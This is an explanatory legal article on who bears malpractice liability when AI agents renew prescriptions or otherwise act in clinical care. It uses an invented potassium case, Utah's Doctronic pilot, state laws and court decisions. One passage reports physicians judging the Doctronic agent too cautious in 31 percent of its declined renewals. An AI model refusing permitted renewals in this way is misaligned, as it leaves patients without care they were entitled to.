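# Malpractice liability and the standard of care when AI agents act in clinical care

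## How the law assigns blame for medical injury, and what an acting agent changes

Medical malpractice is negligence by a health professional or institution in treating a patient. *COVID-19 Vaccination and Medical Liability*, a comparison of 18 countries, explains that in the United States malpractice falls under state law, which derives from English common law, and that patients seek compensation through civil claims. The rules developed around human decisions. A doctor examines a patient and writes an order, and if harm follows, a court compares the doctor's actions with what a competent doctor would have done.

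An AI agent is software that carries out steps in care itself, such as sending a prescription to a pharmacy, rather than only advising a person. Agents differ in their level of authority. Some only recommend, some draft an order that takes effect only after a clinician approves it (sign-off), some act first and have a clinician review the action afterwards, and some act alone. Most legal writing on medical AI concerns software that recommends, and there is little law even on that. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2024), in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*, knew of no court case that had directly addressed liability for healthcare AI, so they reasoned from the general principles of tort, the law of civil wrongs.

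### The potassium case

In this invented case, a woman with heart failure takes spironolactone, a drug that helps the heart but makes the body hold on to potassium. Too much potassium in the blood can stop the heart, so doctors who prescribe the drug check the level with blood tests. Her health system, a hospital with its own clinics, runs an agent that handles renewal requests. When she requests a renewal, the agent searches the hospital's records, finds a normal potassium result from some months earlier and sends the renewal to the pharmacy. An outside laboratory holds a newer, abnormal result that the agent never receives. The patient keeps taking the tablets, and nine days later she has a cardiac arrest, which she survives with brain damage.

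A physician nominally supervises the agent. Renewals go out under the physician's name, and the physician receives a list of them to review afterwards, but had not reviewed this one. A vendor built the agent, and the hospital chose it and connected it to the records. Nobody at either organization decided that day that this patient should stay on this drug.

### What the patient must prove

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The patient must prove each by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not.

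Duty is a legal obligation to take care towards the person harmed. A physician owes it to a patient once they have a treatment relationship. Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care, the level of care the law requires of a provider. US states word the standard differently, but Price, Gerke and Cohen summarise it as roughly the care that a competent physician of the same specialty would give with the resources available. Most states apply a national standard, but some give more weight to local practice. In an American trial, each side hires its own experts to say what competent care would have been, and a lay jury often chooses between them. German courts instead routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion can be decisive, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026).

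Causation has two parts, cause in fact and foreseeability. Cause in fact usually means that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. Foreseeability limits that test, so that defendants are not liable for injuries they could not have predicted. *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* gives the example of a breast reduction, in which the patient may develop malignant hyperthermia, a rare and dangerous reaction to anaesthesia. The reaction would not have happened without the operation, but surgeons and anaesthetists cannot always predict it. Damage, the last element, is an injury that a court can redress, normally with money.

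In the potassium case the damage is plain, and the patient can argue for a duty because she was in the health system's care, but breach is harder to prove. If a doctor had read the outside result and renewed the drug anyway, the claim would be strong. If a doctor had renewed it by hand without the result, the experts would argue over whether a competent doctor would have looked for it or ordered a fresh test. But the physician here did nothing on the day of the renewal, so the patient's lawyer has to look for an earlier breach in the physician's habit of leaving renewals unread, in the hospital's decision to let an agent renew this drug without access to outside results, or in a design that accepts a months-old test as good enough. A court can judge any of these as human conduct, but each is further from the injury than a signature on a prescription would be, which also makes causation harder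 to prove.

### Whom the patient can sue

The patient cannot sue the agent, because courts have traditionally held that machines are not legal persons and so cannot bear legal liability (Schweikart, 2021, *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future?*). That leaves the physician, the hospital and the developer as possible defendants. The claim against the physician is ordinary malpractice. Four further doctrines govern most of the claims she can bring against the hospital and the developer, and most of the defenses they can raise.

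Vicarious liability makes an employer or other principal liable for another person's wrong even when the principal is not at fault. A hospital is liable for negligence by its employees within the scope of their work. Many hospital physicians are independent contractors, so this rule does not cover them, but a patient may still hold the hospital liable under "apparent authority" if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient reasonably relied on that.

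Corporate negligence is a hospital's liability for its own failures in choosing, maintaining or supervising staff, equipment and systems. For example, a hospital has an established duty to check physicians' competence and records before admitting them to its medical staff, and to recheck them periodically, typically every two years.

Product liability falls on the makers and sellers of a defective product. In its strict form, the seller is liable even if it took all possible care, so the patient need not show carelessness. The defect can be a flawed design, a manufacturing error that made one item differ from the design, or inadequate instructions and warnings.

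The learned-intermediary doctrine limits failure-to-warn claims. A drug or device maker meets its duty to warn by warning the clinician instead of the patient, on the theory that the clinician will weigh the risk for that patient and pass on what matters.

### The missing person in the middle

All of these rules developed on the assumption that a licensed person stands between the tool and the patient and makes the decision. This is clearest in how courts treat software. Most courts have hesitated to hold developers of healthcare software liable under product liability, which Price, Gerke and Cohen attribute to a belief that such software only gives recommendations and that the physician ultimately decides. In their own analysis of physicians' liability, a physician chooses the drug in all eight scenarios, which vary by whether the AI recommends the standard treatment, whether the recommendation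 is right and whether the physician follows it. Schweikart also describes medical AI as typically "augmented" intelligence, with the physician as intermediary.

This was a fair description of the software it was written about. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, wants at least the licence to stay with people. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* reports its November 2026 policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. But a rule about licences does not ensure that a doctor makes the decision. In the potassium case, a licensed physician is named on the paperwork but takes no part in the choice.

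The absence affects each rule differently. In ordinary malpractice, the difficulty is with breach, because the standard of care compares what a physician did with what a reasonable physician would have done, and here the conduct to be judged is supervision rather than a prescribing decision. Schweikart sees a further problem with foreseeability. Many AI models are "black boxes" whose reasoning neither maker nor user can follow, so their outputs may be hard to call foreseeable. That concern is real for some systems but has little force here, because the renewal can be explained without looking inside the model. The agent lacked a test result, and gaps between laboratories' records are a familiar hazard. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the AMA has raised a related problem, in which a plausible recommendation rests on incomplete laboratory results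 that the physician may have no way to verify.

Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer whose fault can be attributed to the hospital. If an employed physician supervised the agent carelessly, the doctrine applies as usual. If the physician did nothing wrong, only the agent is left, and software that is not a legal person cannot commit a tort. Schweikart adds that an employer is liable for its employees because it controls their work, so if a court deems an AI fully autonomous, the hospital does not control it and cannot be vicariously liable. This seems too strong for an agent like the one in the potassium case. The hospital decides which drugs the agent may renew and can withdraw that permission at any time, which is arguably more control than it has over many of its doctors. Price, Gerke and Cohen accept that the employment doctrine would fail for a truly autonomous system, but they point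 out that apparent authority does not depend on control and might still apply. They consider the idea of an AI as the underlying wrongdoer speculative.

Corporate negligence applies more easily to an acting agent, because the hospital chose the agent and set its limits. Courts judge a hospital's selection of staff by the care an average hospital takes, but that standard gives less guidance for agents because hospitals have had little time to develop a custom for selecting them. Courts have also seldom required hospitals to oversee treatment decisions as they happen, and Price, Gerke and Cohen doubt that judges would impose such a duty for each AI recommendation on which a physician relies. That reluctance is easier to defend when a physician weighs every recommendation than when an agent renews a prescription and nobody reads the renewal until the drug is at the pharmacy.

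The change helps patients who bring product liability claims. If courts have spared developers because a doctor makes the final decision, that reason no longer applies once the agent sends the prescription. A vendor could still argue that software is a service, not a product, a view courts have also taken, and the patient would still have to identify a defect.

An acting agent creates the most direct difficulty for the learned-intermediary doctrine. Suppose the vendor had told the hospital's physicians, in writing, that the agent does not read results from outside laboratories. A doctor about to approve a renewal could act on that warning by checking for other tests, but a doctor who receives a list of completed renewals has no chance to check before the agent acts. Schweikart cites a similar concern about telemedicine, that the protection the intermediary is supposed to provide weakens when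 a physician deals with a patient only after the prescription exists, and then only through online messages.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81 percent of physicians in its 2026 survey said they use AI in their practices, up from 38 percent in 2023, and that the average number of uses per physician rose from 1.1 to 2.3. The 81 percent may slightly overstate use, because *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, describes it as the share of the 1,692 physicians surveyed who reported "awareness or use".

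The survey is also weak evidence about agents, because most of the uses that physicians report are reading and paperwork. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, lists them:

| Use of AI | Share of physicians |
|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 28% |
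| Chart summaries | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' portal messages | 19% |
| Translation | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 17% |

None of these categories describes software that renews a drug or orders a test on its own. A survey of physicians might miss such software anyway, since a hospital can install an agent that its doctors rarely use. The figures do show that AI is now ordinary in medical work and that doctors are uneasy about the law. They ranked clear liability frameworks highest among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI tools, and 85 percent wanted a say in decisions to adopt the tools.

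The dispute over acting agents is mostly between institutions. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. He described "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control the agents and be responsible for them. Anderson said that in most states the provider is liable when a patient is harmed, with or without AI. He saw a possible sign of change in the fact that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, had obtained malpractice insurance.

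Physicians are pressing for a different allocation of liability. In late October the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) notes in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also criticizes the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts, by which one party agrees to pay another's losses from claims. Vaidya (2026) gives the AMA's reasoning in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*: doctors do not control much of how others develop and deploy these tools, so the law should not expect them, as the older rules do, to prevent the software from harming patients.

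In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended. It wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and it wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be held responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. The AMA represents physicians, whom patients now sue, and its proposals would shift the cost to others. Hospitals, Bettelheim reports, generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is urging the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, to avoid monitoring requirements that are too burdensome for a product's level of risk.

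## Establishing what the agent did and who authorised it

Before a court can divide blame among a physician, a hospital and a vendor, someone has to reconstruct what happened. In an ordinary malpractice case this is often quick, because the chart shows who saw the patient and who signed the order. If an AI agent acted, the chart may show only a physician's name and a time. The patient's lawyer has to find out what the software did, what information it had and who allowed it to act.

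### Placing the action at a level of authority

The agent's level of authority determines which human conduct the court will examine. If the agent in the potassium case had only recommended the renewal, a doctor would have written the prescription, and the dispute would be about that doctor's decision. If it had drafted the renewal for sign-off, a doctor would still have made the final decision, but would have relied mostly on what the agent displayed. The agent actually sent the renewal and added it to a list for later review, so the court will examine the hospital's choice to permit this and the physician's failure to read the list for nine days. If there had been no list to review, the court would examine only the conduct of the people who set up and monitored the agent.

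The level of autonomy depends on the particular action, since one agent may send simple renewals itself and hold complicated ones for a doctor. The hospital's written policy is not conclusive evidence of that level. If the policy requires a physician to approve every renewal but the software lets the physician approve sixty at once with a single click, the agent is in practice close to acting alone.

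### The records and what they settle

The lawyer therefore needs records of the event itself. For the potassium case the main ones are these:

| Record | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Inputs the agent saw | Whether it had the newer potassium result, and how old the result it relied on was |
| Model version and instructions | Which software made the decision, so that experts test the right one |
| Tool calls (the agent's requests to other systems) | Whether it searched for outside results, what came back, and when it sent the prescription |
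| Thresholds and permissions | How old a test it could accept, which drugs it could renew, and who chose those limits |
| Escalation events | Whether it flagged the case for a person, and whether anyone responded |
| Sign-off and review log | Who opened or approved the renewal, when, and for how long |

No single organisation holds all the relevant records. The vendor may keep the model's logs, the hospital the record of who opened which screen, and the laboratory the record of what it transmitted. The laboratory's record matters a great deal here because the agent may have never received the abnormal result for any of several reasons, each of which points to a different defendant. The laboratory may not have sent it, the hospital's system may have rejected it, or the agent may have searched only the hospital's own files.

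Records of tool calls show what the agent did. An explanation generated by a language model is weaker evidence, because it can be plausible without matching what produced the decision. Running the agent again may not reproduce the decision, since the vendor may have updated the model and even the same model can give different answers to the same input. A physician's approval after two seconds is strong evidence that the physician did not look for outside results, but a screen that stayed open for five minutes does not prove that anyone read it. Companies may delete logs on a schedule, so the patient's lawyer has to demand early that they be preserved.

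The recorded thresholds and permissions can usually be traced to the people who set them. Somebody decided that a potassium result from months earlier was recent enough, and an email or a committee's minutes may show who made that decision and what they knew about the risk.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

The word "agent" can mislead here because in law it means a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot consent to that relationship. It also has no assets to pay damages with and no licence for a board to revoke. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US agency law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

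A court must therefore attribute the renewal to a person or an organisation, as it would if an infusion pump delivered the wrong dose. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that a human agent acted outside the job, but when software exceeds its permissions, somebody has designed, configured or maintained it badly, and the dispute is about which person or organisation did so.

### California's bar on the autonomy defence

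In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not avoid that attribution by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The definition of AI includes systems at any level of autonomy, so the rule covers software that recommends as well as software that acts.

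The statute removes a defence but does not create a new claim, so the patient must still prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Defendants keep every other affirmative defence and may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, as the California Legislature clarified by amendment in September 2025. Baker Botts, a law firm, reads the law as shifting accountability to those who built, modified or deployed the system. This is correct in that they must answer the claim, but they can still defeat it.

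If the potassium case arose in California, the hospital could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had decided on its own to renew the drug. It could argue that the laboratory had failed to send the result, or that the vendor had hidden the gap in the agent's access to records. It would be harder to deal with a vendor's argument that nobody could have foreseen the agent's mistake. The statute permits evidence on foreseeability, but when nobody can fully explain the model, this argument is very close to the prohibited defence that the agent acted on its own. California courts will have to distinguish the two.

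### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

The most detailed public record of an AI agent's authority to act comes from Utah, where Doctronic's agent has handled prescription renewals since January 2026. The company needed permission because state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a trial, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The terms are in the Utah office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which, despite its title, was signed in October 2025 by the office, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

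Under the narrow waiver, the Division agrees not to treat the agent's renewals as unlicensed practice and relaxes some telehealth rules. It also agrees not to discipline a provider whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. The agreement does not change injured patients' legal remedies. It makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring and operating the agent and requires the company to cover claims against the two state bodies. The Division will therefore not discipline a physician just for being named on a renewal they did not read, but the physician can still be sued for malpractice.

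Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this amounts to giving a medical licence to something that is not human. The comparison fits what the agent does but not its legal position, because Utah has made a temporary promise to a company, and the Office can end that promise at any time for any reason.

#### The phases of physician review

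Doctronic's plan, which is part of the agreement, moves the agent through three levels of authority:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Level of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Drafts for sign-off |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Acts and is reviewed afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals, each month | Acts alone in most cases |

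Two patients could therefore receive the same drug from the same agent and have quite different cases, depending on when they asked for it.

Published accounts disagree about what the first 250 refers to. Fortune (2026) described 250 renewals per medication category and Medical Economics (2026) the first 250 decisions in each drug class, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), in *JAMA Health Forum*, referred to the first 250 patients. The agreement supports the *JAMA Health Forum* version, because it refers to patients across all drugs both where it describes the workflow and where it sets out the review.

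The approved drug list has nine classes. If the count is by class, physicians would have to review 250 renewals in each, or 2,250 in total, before the agent could act without sign-off across the whole list. If the count is by patient, the first 250 patients could all be taking blood pressure tablets, and the agent could then start renewing blood thinners before a physician had checked any such renewals.

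The agreement also lists measures of how often the agent and physician agree for Doctronic to track, but sets no minimum. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, whose agent renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion counts requests instead of patients, and physicians must agree with its agent on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

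#### Drugs, escalation and the missing laboratory result

Doctronic's agent can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient verifies their identity and photographs the bottle or label. The agent checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records, and then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It must pass the request to a physician if it finds conflicting information or a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the case falls outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician's review.

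The list includes spironolactone, the drug in the potassium case. This is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), which describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The agent asks whether the patient has completed the appropriate tests, but a patient who had the blood test and never heard the result could truthfully answer yes.

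The memorandum acknowledges that a Surescripts record does not reliably include laboratory values, and that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the agent mainly handles. The Office still decided not to require access to the patient's full health record for renewals. It argued that clinicians and pharmacists often renew drugs on equally limited information, and that requiring the full record would exclude many patients, since about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It proposed instead that Doctronic recommend sharing the record or having a free telehealth visit, and note the reason if the patient declines both. In a lawsuit, that note would be evidence of what the company offered and what the patient refused.

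The Office also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. It also wanted to require questions about bleeding before each renewal of three blood thinners, and a recent blood panel for the diuretic chlorthalidone. It proposed no specific rule for spironolactone.

Doctronic promised to log every decision point and keep the logs available for review. But the agreement exempts the agent from a telehealth rule on creating medical records and making them available to patients, so an injured patient may have to sue to see the log. The company must also send the state monthly reports that include any complaint or bad outcome it learns of. These reports could help a patient prove that the company already knew of a problem.

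#### Insurance, standard of care and liability

The agreement does not require malpractice insurance, though Doctronic has bought a policy. Contrary to Fortune's report, that policy does not ensure that the AI is held to the same legal standards as a doctor, because an insurer cannot choose the standard that a court applies. The agreement does not set a standard of care for lawsuits either. However, it limits the number of renewals by reference to "the accepted standard of care" and compares the agent's decisions with those physicians usually make, and a patient's expert could cite both promises.

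Doctronic's contract with patients has changed more. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected that the company's terms of service excluded liability for malpractice, denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgment, and asked the company to remove all three terms for renewals.

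Doctronic's *Terms of Service* now mostly comply. Under them, the patient has a relationship with a named physician, and each renewal counts as that physician's practice of medicine, whether or not the physician reviews it. For renewals, a cap at the limits of the applicable insurance has replaced the $200 cap. Disputes go to individual arbitration unless the patient opts out within 30 days.

On paper, the person who authorised the renewal may be a physician who never saw it. This gives the patient a licensed physician to sue, but it assigns the decision to someone who had no part in it. Meanwhile, the company that designed the process limits its exposure to the size of an insurance policy that the state did not require it to buy. Nobody knows whether a court would accept this arrangement. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with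 a new role for AI* that courts have not worked out who is liable for such systems, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In a letter of 20 April, it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board argued that each renewal requires a new clinical decision about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without one may spend months or years on the wrong treatment. It also accused the state of letting AI or financial motives override patient safety. The American College of Physicians objected too, opposing any renewal that a physician does not review when it is made.

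State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, denies any financial motive and points out that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It mainly argues that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because it was still in Phase One, with a physician approving every renewal. This is the view of the officials who run the pilot, not a legal finding. It answers the board's concern only during Phase One, and that concern is much stronger for the later phases.

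Early results are reassuring on the limited question of whether physicians agree with the agent's recommendations to renew. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases in the first five months, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed 91 percent of the time. Counting a second reviewer, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent. When the agent declined to renew, physicians thought it too cautious in 31 percent of cases.

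These were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent review. A more basic limitation is that they judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. In the potassium case, a physician who saw only the old, normal result might well have agreed with the agent, and the renewal would have counted as a success. After about three months the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but every renewal until then had needed a practitioner's authorisation.

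According to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in Phase One seven months after it began, and the Office had set up a joint working group with the board. Fierce Healthcare describes Phase Two as a check of 10 percent of cases, but the agreement requires review of every renewal for 1,000 patients. The Office can amend the plan in writing, so a lawyer would need any amendments as well as the original. Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the board, that they had removed one drug from the list and clarified the liability terms.

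The agreement's first twelve months ended in October 2026, and it allows one extension of up to a year. Utah has also approved other pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Legion, Nolla Health and August AI alongside Doctronic. Nolla's agent may write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). This is a larger step than renewing a prescription, because no doctor has already chosen the drug.

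### A maker that accepted liability

Responsibility is simpler to assign in autonomous retinal screening. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic take the photographs, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in a year. No physician reads the images first. The maker, Digital Diagnostics, has accepted liability for the output when clinics use the product as intended.

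The maker of the retinal software can promise this more easily because the software answers one question from images taken for that purpose and can reject images of poor quality. Doctronic's agent depends on patients' memories and on records that other organisations keep, so more of its possible errors begin outside the company. But Doctronic chose that design, and it could have excluded drugs that are unsafe to renew without laboratory results. The retinal software maker's promise covers a wrong result, but not a clinic's failure to act on a correct referral.

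### State laws that require a clinician's review

Other states have moved in the opposite direction from Utah by requiring human review by law. In Texas, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations must review the records it creates according to standards set by the state's medical board, and must tell patients that they use it. Doctronic's terms cite this statute, Health and Safety Code section 183.005, and leave final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment with the physician. A 2025 Illinois law forbids licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, and from using AI-generated treatment plans that they have not reviewed and approved.

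Laws like these make the review log more important. A Texas physician who left AI-created records unread might have broken a statutory duty as well as a hospital policy, and the log would be the simplest way to prove it. But the Texas duty is to review records, and it does not plainly require sign-off before an agent acts. A physician who read the potassium renewal that evening might comply with the statute even though the pharmacy had already filled the prescription.

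## What courts have decided about clinical software

No leading case involves an AI agent that renewed a prescription by itself. The closest cases involve ordinary software that produced a report, displayed an order or suggested a drug. A judge hearing the potassium case would probably start from those.

### The Stanford review

Michelle Mello and her Stanford colleague Neel Guha published the main survey of these decisions in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024. According to their own summary, Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), they reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software. Some of the injuries happened outside health care. The decisions fall into three groups, which Dinerstein, in *When A.I. Fails Patients, Who's Accountable?*, describes in more detail:

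| What went wrong | Whom patients sue | Typical allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Software for managing care or resources was defective | Developer and hospital | The developer sold a defective product, or the hospital selected, maintained or updated it badly |
| A clinician relied on software when making a decision | Physician | The physician should have checked the recommendation or ignored it |
| Software inside a medical device malfunctioned | Physician, hospital and developer | Someone used, installed or maintained the device carelessly |

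Kusterbeck, who interviewed Guha, reported that most of the 51 cases involved defective or malfunctioning software, such as programs that a hospital had failed to update. Kusterbeck wrongly described all 51 as malpractice cases. Guha concluded that courts were treating AI much like traditional software.

If that continues, decisions about older software are a fair guide to how a court will approach an AI agent, but they are less useful for predicting whether the patient will win. Most states require a patient who sues a manufacturer to show that a reasonable, safer design was available. With a conventional program, an expert can point to the faulty rule or the confusing screen. An AI model's error may not be traceable to a specific fault like these, and Mello and Guha found that patients already struggle to identify a defect in devices whose workings they cannot see. The potassium case largely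 avoids this difficulty, because the likely faults are a missing laboratory connection and a limit on the age of test results.

The three leading cases all reached an appeal court after a trial judge granted summary judgment to the defendants. A judge may end a case this way, without a trial, only if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. An appeal court that reverses such a ruling decides only that the case should continue, not that anyone was at fault.

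### Sampson v. HeartWise: a normal report and a missed heart condition

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The two family doctors who owned the clinic licensed a screening program from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's Texas headquarters, where employees entered them into software that marked each result as normal or abnormal. No independent doctor checked the report before it went back to the clinic.

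The report listed Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. The software had used only measurements, and one of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound images while Sampson was alive. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he had a clean bill of health. He collapsed and died 17 days later, and an autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle.

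His widow sued for wrongful death, alleging negligence and fraud. The trial judge ruled for every defendant. In the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, decided in May 2023, the justices reached a separate result on each theory:

| Theory | Defendant | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked for summary judgment on it |
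| Negligence | HeartWise | Failed | Diagnosis was the doctors' job, and no expert faulted the program |
| Fraud | HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that Sampson had relied on its website |
| Fraud | Clinic | Failed | He saw the material in its waiting room only after he had come for the tests |

The ruling on the clinic and its doctors was purely procedural. The court did not consider whether they had been careless. Two justices would have upheld the judgment for the clinic and doctors because the widow had not first raised the mistake with the trial judge.

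The negligence ruling in HeartWise's favour matters more to software companies. Under the licence, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court concluded that HeartWise could be responsible only for entering the measurements wrongly or using inaccurate protocols, the rules by which the software judged a result. The widow had alleged neither. She had accused the company of misreading the tests and failing to refer her husband to a cardiologist, which were the doctors' tasks.

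Her experts also weakened this part of her case. One of them, a cardiologist, testified that the program was meant for people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. He said expressly that he was not criticising HeartWise. On appeal she argued that the company had designed the program badly, but she had not alleged this in her complaint and no expert had supported it. The court added that her allegations concerned medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs, and both sides agreed that the statute did not cover HeartWise.

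*AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, from Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises companies, cites the case as an example of how contract terms can help defend against liability. The licence clearly helped HeartWise, but it was one of several reasons for the decision, and the court did not rule out claims that a program's protocols are wrong.

The licence also did not stop the fraud claim. HeartWise told the court that it sold a screening program and left diagnosis to doctors, but in its brochure it promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for heart disease and other conditions. The justices did not decide whether the company's advertising was false or had caused the death, because the defendants had not raised those points before the trial judge. One justice would have ended the fraud claim too, partly because Sampson had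 written on a form at the clinic that he heard about it from his sister.

### Lowe v. Cerner: an order that started the next morning

Michael Taylor, who was 25 and had sleep apnoea, had his gall bladder removed at Virginia Hospital Center in April 2016. His surgeon, Alexandra Booth, wanted a monitor to track his blood oxygen continuously from 4:34 that afternoon and sound an alarm if it fell. She entered the order in software made by Cerner, choosing "daily" and "once" from the menus. She did not know that choosing "once" had moved the start to 10:00 the next morning.

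The hospital had set that default to suit the times when its pharmacy filled medication orders. But Cerner had built the order screen to keep showing 4:34 p.m., and the hospital could not change this. The correct start time appeared on a second screen, where Booth had to approve her orders. That screen held 30 orders, with the oxygen order last, and showed full details for only the first few unless she scrolled. Booth approved all 30 together, as the software allowed.

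Taylor spent the night without the monitor. Nurses found his vital signs normal at 5:01 a.m. but missed a check due at about 9:00. At around 10:30 Booth found him unresponsive, and he was left with brain damage.

His grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, and sued Cerner separately for $50 million. She argued that the company had designed the software negligently and failed to warn users. The trial judge granted summary judgment to Cerner. The federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states reversed by two votes to one. In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation*, Judge Keenan (2022) explained why both claims should go to trial.

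#### Design

Under Virginia law, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that a product fell short of government safety standards, industry standards or the reasonable expectations of consumers. Cerner's software had a federal certification for safe design. Keenan held that the certification did not rule out a defect, because Lowe was relying on industry standards and consumer expectations.

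Her experts used published standards for the usability of health records. One expert said the order screen gave the doctor too little feedback about what the software had done automatically. The other said good software warns users about likely errors and makes them easy to correct. Booth testified about users' expectations, saying that a competitor's system at another medical center had not caused her this problem. Keenan concluded that a jury could find two defects: the misleading time on the order screen and the group approval of orders that the doctor had not seen in full.

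#### Causation

The trial judge had faulted Lowe's experts for not ruling out the surgeon, the nurses and the hospital as causes of the injury. Keenan held that Virginia law does not require this. One injury can have several proximate causes (causes close enough to the harm for the law to count), and each negligent party is liable. Lowe had to show that Taylor would not have been injured without Cerner's negligence. To escape liability by blaming someone else, Cerner would have to prove that its own negligence had not contributed "in the slightest degree".

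#### Warning

A doctor at another hospital had complained in 2009 that Cerner's software delayed a patient's medication until the next day. Cerner responded by displaying the start time in a brighter colour at that hospital. Keenan held that the complaint was enough to show that Cerner knew of the danger, even though the complaint did not mention any harm to the patient. She also held that Cerner had a duty to warn Booth, as a user of the software, as well as the hospital that had bought it. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington's highest court had required a maker of surgical robots to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon.

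#### The dissent

Judge Wilkinson, who dissented, thought the link between the software and the injury too speculative for a jury. Staff had used the system for six years without an accident, he wrote, and Booth had overlooked a start time that the second screen displayed correctly. Boranian (2022), on a blog about drug and device litigation, also noted that the system displayed the correct time when it asked for confirmation. Wilkinson added that hospital staff had missed the anaesthetist's handwritten order for the same monitoring, so they might not have followed a correct order from Booth either. He feared that suits like this would discourage useful technology.

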